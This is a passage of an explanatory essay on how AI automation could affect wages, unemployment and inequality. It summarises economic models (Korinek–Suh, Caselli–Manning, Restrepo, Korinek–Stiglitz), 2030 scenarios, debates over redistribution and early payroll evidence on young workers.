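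Automating research has the opposite effect. In the main model, the wage never falls below productivity A, so discoveries that raise A also raise wages, even when labor is no longer scarce. Korinek and Suh show that with enough automation, higher output funds more machines, which make more discoveries, and both output and wages grow toward infinity in a finite time. They expect that fixed resources would eventually limit both production and research. But they did not model the two effects together, so their results don't show which would be stronger.

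A society might also reserve some jobs for humans, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. If there were enough of this work, labor could stay scarce and wages could keep growing. But this protection might not last. If AI judges proved fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving cases to people.

A government could go further and slow automation in general. In the 20-year scenario, limits that take effect around year 14 keep wages growing when they would otherwise collapse. The lost output is small at first, but eventually it amounts to almost everything the economy could have produced. By then, transfers would cost much less than slowing automation.

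Wage gaps can also widen without showing up in the average. In another extension, workers differ in the most complex task they can do. A shrinking group at the top earns more and more, while everyone else earns only the return on capital. People with the most valuable skills lose the most when machines become able to do their work.

### The case for higher wages

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion. In their simplest model, workers receive whatever output is left after paying for capital:

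total wages = output − (r + δ) × capital

Any additional capital earns only what it adds to output, so if the interest rate r stays the same, the direct gain from better technology goes to workers. With many goods and many kinds of workers, average wages still rise as long as investment goods, such as machinery, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data suggest that investment goods have become relatively cheaper.

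Caselli and Manning also found that at least one group of workers must gain, and that all workers gain if people can move freely between occupations. The published version, *Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019), makes the more cautious claim that technology is "unlikely" to lower wages for all workers.

Much of Caselli and Manning's disagreement with Korinek and Suh comes from the interest rate. In Korinek and Suh's simulations of AGI, the return on capital after depreciation rises from about 6 percent to 40 percent, because rapid automation creates uses for far more capital than people have saved. Caselli and Manning treated rising interest rates as a hypothetical exception and saw no clear reason for them. If capital could adjust at once and keep its return constant, wages in the Korinek–Suh model would also rise until machines could do every task.

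The more hopeful result does not cover what happens after that. It depends on labor being the only input that people cannot reproduce, and Caselli and Manning name two possible exceptions, a scarce mineral and robots identical to people. With such robots, wages and prices are both zero in the end state of their model, and they concede that they cannot use it to show how an economy would get there.

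Restrepo (2025) considers AGI directly in *We Won't be Missed*. If the computing needed to replace a bookkeeper could otherwise produce $30,000 of output a year, employing the bookkeeper saves that amount, and competition sets the wage at that level. People may still do some work that growth does not depend on, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, but their pay cannot exceed the cost of replacing them either. As computing power keeps growing, labor's share of income falls toward zero. In a version of the model where AI also does research, wages rise with technology, but output rises faster.

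Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages end up no lower than before AGI. If a small group of workers could earn more by leaving the AGI economy and producing things the old way, their move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so average pay cannot have fallen below its old level.

The argument depends on which starting point is used for comparison. Restrepo starts from an economy in which computers do no work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that workers might still lose in moving from today's partial automation to full automation. Both can be right, because in the earlier table the wage is 1.00 with no automation, 1.46 in between, and 1.00 again at the end. In the AGI simulations, wages also collapse to what workers would have earned with no automation, and today's workers earn nearly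 three times that.

How suddenly workers would lose pay depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly, although particular groups suffer temporary declines. If computing power is plentiful and the obstacle is working out how to automate each task, a breakthrough can suddenly cut a group's pay. Thompson and colleagues expect scarce computing power to limit the automation of some tasks and missing capabilities to limit others. They also think workers might not receive the market value of their work if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

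Restrepo's guarantee also fails if land or another resource is scarce, because workers who went back to the old methods would have to compete with the AGI economy for it. Restrepo answers that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, the combined income from wages and scarce resources would still rise. That protects people who own those resources, but a worker who rents a home and owns no land could still end up poorer.

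## Does AI cause unemployment, and what has it done to jobs and wages so far?

New technology normally creates income, and when people spend it they support other jobs. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore reject the "lump-of-labor fallacy", the belief that an economy has a fixed number of jobs, so any job lost to a machine is gone for good. In the models of machine labor and AGI, wages fall until everyone who wants a job has one. Real labor markets may not adjust so smoothly, and technology can cause unemployment if wages don't fall or if jobs disappear faster than workers can find new ones.

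### Wages that do not fall

An efficiency wage is one that an employer keeps above the market-clearing level because lower pay would reduce workers' effort, morale or health. For example, workers may stop trying hard if they think it unfair that owners are cutting pay while visibly getting rich from new machines.

In the earlier example, the arrival of 44 units of machine labor cut the total pay of 100 workers from 50 to 41.7. If employers instead keep paying each worker 0.5 to protect morale, they want only 100 units of labor in all. Machines supply 44 of them, so 44 people lose their jobs. Output stays at 100 instead of rising to 120, although the owners of the machines still earn 22. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that if workers receive no share of the gains from the technology, they could reduce their effort enough to outweigh those gains.

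Employers may also pay extra because they can't watch their workers all the time. A worker who earns more than the going rate has something to lose by shirking. But when every employer does this, wages are too high for everyone to find work. Carl Shapiro and Stiglitz described this kind of unemployment in 1984.

In the grimmest version, a person's work is worth less than the food and shelter they need to do it. Suppose the work is worth $10 a day but food and shelter cost $15. An employer who pays $10 gets a worker too weak to do the job, and one who pays $15 loses $5 a day. Nobody hires this person unless the government covers part of their living costs. Stiglitz first applied this reasoning to developing countries, and Korinek and Stiglitz think it could apply to low-skilled workers in rich countries if automation goes far enough.

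These kinds of unemployment can be permanent. They can rise even when inequality has not changed, if workers learn more about how unequal incomes are. In theory, minimum wages could also keep pay too high, but Korinek and Stiglitz point out that modest increases in the United States have hardly affected employment.

### Jobs that vanish too quickly

Some people are always between jobs. If a share s of employed workers leave or lose their jobs each month, and a share f of unemployed workers find one, unemployment settles at

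s / (s + f)

Unemployment is 3.8 percent when the job-loss rate, s, is 0.92 percent and the job-finding rate, f, is 23 percent, which are roughly the US figures in Korinek's latest model. It would rise to 7.4 percent if either technology doubled the job-loss rate or people took twice as long to find work.

AI could cause unemployment while the economy adjusts to it. A worker whose skills have become obsolete has to learn new ones or find out which jobs still need the old ones. New businesses may be slow to hire because entrepreneurs can't raise money quickly. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that markets without help are not good at moving an economy from one structure to another.

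Their main example is the Great Depression. In their account, better farming methods meant the country needed fewer people to grow its food. Farm prices and incomes fell, so farmers bought fewer goods from the cities, and city workers suffered too. Farm workers needed to move to the cities and learn new skills, but they couldn't borrow the money to do so. By the late 1920s the long migration from farms to cities had reversed. The economy didn't recover until the Second World War, when government spending created factory jobs and moved and trained people to fill them.

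This is one interpretation among several, and many economists put more weight on bank failures and the shrinking supply of money. American farmers were also already struggling in the mid-1920s, when the cities were booming. The war raised total spending enormously, so it is hard to know how much the retraining mattered. But the example shows how a technology could hurt workers in industries it never touched, because the workers it displaces buy less from those industries.

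The two routes can reinforce each other. If workers judge a fair wage by what they earned last year, employers will cut pay only slowly after a labor-saving invention, and unemployment will last longer.

### Jobs and meaning

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if people get meaning from work, subsidizing jobs is better than giving everyone a basic income. Suppose a machine can do someone's job for $20,000 a year, and the person needs $30,000. With a $10,000 subsidy, the person could keep the job and earn $30,000, because the employer would pay the other $20,000, while a $30,000 grant would provide only the income.

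The subsidy is better only if the person would rather have the job than the free time. Korinek and Stiglitz note that most people live meaningful lives in retirement, and that the dignity of work may be a product of a world where labor is scarce. Retirement is an imperfect comparison, though, because retired people can look back on a career and most of their friends have stopped working too.

### Three scenarios for 2030

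Korinek and colleagues quantify the second route in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published in September 2026 by the Anthropic Institute. The institute is part of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and Korinek now works there as an economist. The paper states that its views are not necessarily the company's.

Korinek and colleagues divide US workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, who make up 62 percent, have management, professional, sales and office jobs. AI can do some of their tasks but none of the work done by the other group, which includes electricians. The first five rows of the table are assumptions, and the rest are results.

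| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the economy that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
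| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest case, AI would be hard to notice in national statistics. In the substantial case, growth would be faster than at the height of the dot-com boom, and the labor share would fall almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme case, nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed.

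Cognitive workers lose their jobs in the extreme case because AI takes over about half of their work. The rest of the economy needs more people, but an office worker can't quickly become an electrician. Korinek and colleagues assume that in normal times, searching for a job outside a worker's own group is 17 percent as effective as searching within it. In the extreme case, they lower this to 4 percent, partly because so many people would be looking for new kinds of work at once.

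Slow job searches explain only part of the unemployment. When Korinek and colleagues let cognitive wages adjust immediately in the extreme case, cognitive unemployment is only 2.6 percent, but the cognitive wage is 42 percent lower than it would be without AI. Employers keep most of these workers because their wages have fallen so far. When wages adjust very slowly, the cognitive wage ends up 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but unemployment reaches 24 percent. So the high unemployment in the table requires both of Korinek and Stiglitz's routes, and policies that speed up wage cuts would mostly replace job losses with wage losses.

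Average wages depend heavily on investment, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model of a wage collapse. In the extreme case, average wages are 9.7 percent higher than without AI, but they are 9.2 percent lower if the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns.

These scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI would be able to do and how people would use it. The typical answers led to results close to the substantial case, though this is better evidence of what the public expects than of what will happen.

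The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and the kind of chain reaction in the Depression example, in which unemployed people spend less and other workers lose their jobs too. Both omissions could make the extreme case too mild. But Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who reviewed the work doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all, and that some thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment.

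### How much redistribution would workers need?

Workers as a group earn about as much in the extreme case as they would have without AI. If output without AI is 100, workers receive 60. With AI, output is 132 and workers receive 45 percent of it, which is again about 60:

0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60

The economist Alex Tabarrok, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Cowen, built a broader argument on this arithmetic. In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), Tabarrok supposes that output per person would grow by 2 percent a year without AI and that labor would keep 60 percent of it. If AI raises growth to g, the labor share can fall over ten years to

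60% × (1.02 / (1 + g))^10

before workers as a group are worse off. At 5 percent growth, the limit is about 45 percent. At 10 percent growth, it is about 28 percent.

Tabarrok then compares three views of AI. A pessimist about its economic value expects growth of 2.1 percent and a labor share of 56.6 percent, so workers need a transfer of 2.7 percent of GDP. A more optimistic economist expects growth of 4.1 percent and a labor share of 51.4 percent, so workers need no transfer. A technology optimist expects the labor share to fall to 22.9 percent but also expects growth of 10 percent, so the transfer is only 5.3 percent of GDP.

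The argument works well when AI is very productive, but it fails if AI replaces many people without doing their work much better or more cheaply. Korinek and colleagues combined the AI capabilities of their substantial case with the disruption of their extreme case and a limited supply of capital. GDP was 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but compensating cognitive workers would have taken 84 percent of the gain.

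Even when total labor income holds steady, individual workers can lose a lot. In the extreme case, if output without AI is 100, the combined pay of cognitive workers, such as accountants, falls from about 37 to 26, while that of all other workers, such as electricians, rises from about 23 to 34. Restoring the cognitive group's income would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined.

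Losses would also vary among cognitive workers. Korinek and colleagues assume that all cognitive workers earn the same wage and that anyone who changes occupation immediately earns the full wage in the new one. In past layoffs, people who found new jobs typically took pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent, and those who changed occupation lost the most.

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, replies that this overstates how hard it is to adjust. An accountant can retire while a young person trains as a nurse rather than an accountant, and neither has to be unemployed. Tabarrok concedes that this kind of turnover wouldn't help much by 2030. Shifting taxes from labor to consumption would also help people with jobs, but people without wages would gain nothing from the lower tax on wages. If labor's share is 45 percent, each dollar shifted saves workers 55 cents, because owners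 of capital pay that part of the consumption tax.

Korinek and colleagues say that transfers this large in response to new technology have no precedent. Tabarrok points to US unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and to Britain's payment of about 5 percent of GDP to slaveowners after abolition. These cases show that governments can find the money, but neither is good evidence that a government would pay displaced workers 9 percent of GDP every year. The US benefits were a temporary response to an emergency, and Britain made a single payment to a powerful group of property owners.

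### What has happened to jobs and pay so far

Early studies of AI at work were encouraging for beginners. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents solved about 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Novices gained about twice that, while the most experienced agents gained little, apparently because the assistant passed on what the best agents already knew. The study covered one company and measured productivity, not later hiring.

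Payroll records suggest that AI may hurt beginners first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, a large US payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month through June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore at 89 percent of its starting level, instead of the 110 percent it would have reached by growing as fast as in the less exposed ones. This shortfall of about 19 percent was up from 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

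Total employment among young workers was only about 2 percent lower than in November 2022, so the 19 percent gap doesn't mean that 19 percent of them lost their jobs. The gap widens whenever someone takes a less exposed job instead of an exposed one, because this lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employment at the companies they studied grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of jobs.

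The details fit an effect of AI fairly well. Young workers' employment weakened mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and employers mostly hired fewer people instead of dismissing more. Base pay changed little, as we would expect if wages are slow to fall. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology companies.

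However, the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how much education each occupation requires, and some differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. Their sample includes only companies that stayed in the data throughout and has relatively few small firms. National surveys show a smaller gap. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the same research, adds that estimates adjusted for each company's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the gap.

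Other US research is mixed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that also found declining junior employment. A related note from the lab describes a study by Johnston and Makridis, using data through 2024, that found job gains in industries more exposed to AI. Tucker found less hiring of young workers in exposed industries just after ChatGPT's release, but some of that decline may have started earlier. These results do not necessarily conflict, because an industry can expand while hiring fewer beginners.

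In 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared Danish workers who use AI with those who don't, linking a survey of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official data on their pay and hours. They found that two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effects were close to zero, and effects larger than a percent or two were unlikely. This is stronger evidence against large early effects than national averages are. But the study mostly covers a period before AI could carry out long tasks by itself, and because it follows people who already have jobs, it could miss a drop in hiring.

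AI may also be slowing pay growth without anyone losing a job. *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage growth* (Hale, 2026) reports on research suggesting this. The payroll study could miss such a slowdown because its pay data exclude bonuses and shares, and because comparing occupations does not reveal a change that affects all of them.

We can't tell from the lack of large effects so far which 2030 scenario is more likely, because Korinek and colleagues start all three from the same conditions in mid-2026, and nearly all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

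### Inequality among workers, and between workers and owners

AI can widen the gap between some workers and others, or between workers as a group and the owners of capital. The payroll evidence concerns the gap among workers, since it compares young workers in different occupations and doesn't measure profits. The labor share concerns the gap between workers and owners of capital.

In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers fall behind other workers, while capital income rises to 81 percent above its level without AI. We can't infer from the scenario whether overall pay would become more unequal than it is today, because both groups of workers start with the same wage. In reality, managers and professionals earn more than most manual workers, so a fall in their pay could at first narrow the gap among workers, even as capital owners pull ahead of both groups.

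Brown (2026) reported in *How AI might reshape the economy* that the US labor share fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The seven-point gap between this figure and the 60 percent in the scenarios does not measure AI's effect so far. Economists measure the labor share in several ways, 60 percent is a conventional starting value, and the share was already shrinking before AI spread.

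One explanation for that longer decline is that employers have gained power over workers. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, a 2024 Economic Policy Institute report, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer blame slow wage growth on deliberate policy choices. They point to the decline of unions and the federal minimum wage's loss of value, and they think technology had little to do with slow wage growth. In their view, the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen workers' bargaining position.

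Bargaining power matters most when workers produce more than they earn. If someone's work is worth $30 an hour and the employer pays $20, a union could win a raise without making the job unprofitable. Bargaining for higher pay, like raising the minimum wage, works less well once a machine can do the job more cheaply, unless the union can also influence whether the employer buys the machine. The Economic Policy Institute's argument is therefore more convincing about the past few decades, when employers still needed most of their workers, than about an economy where machines can replace them.
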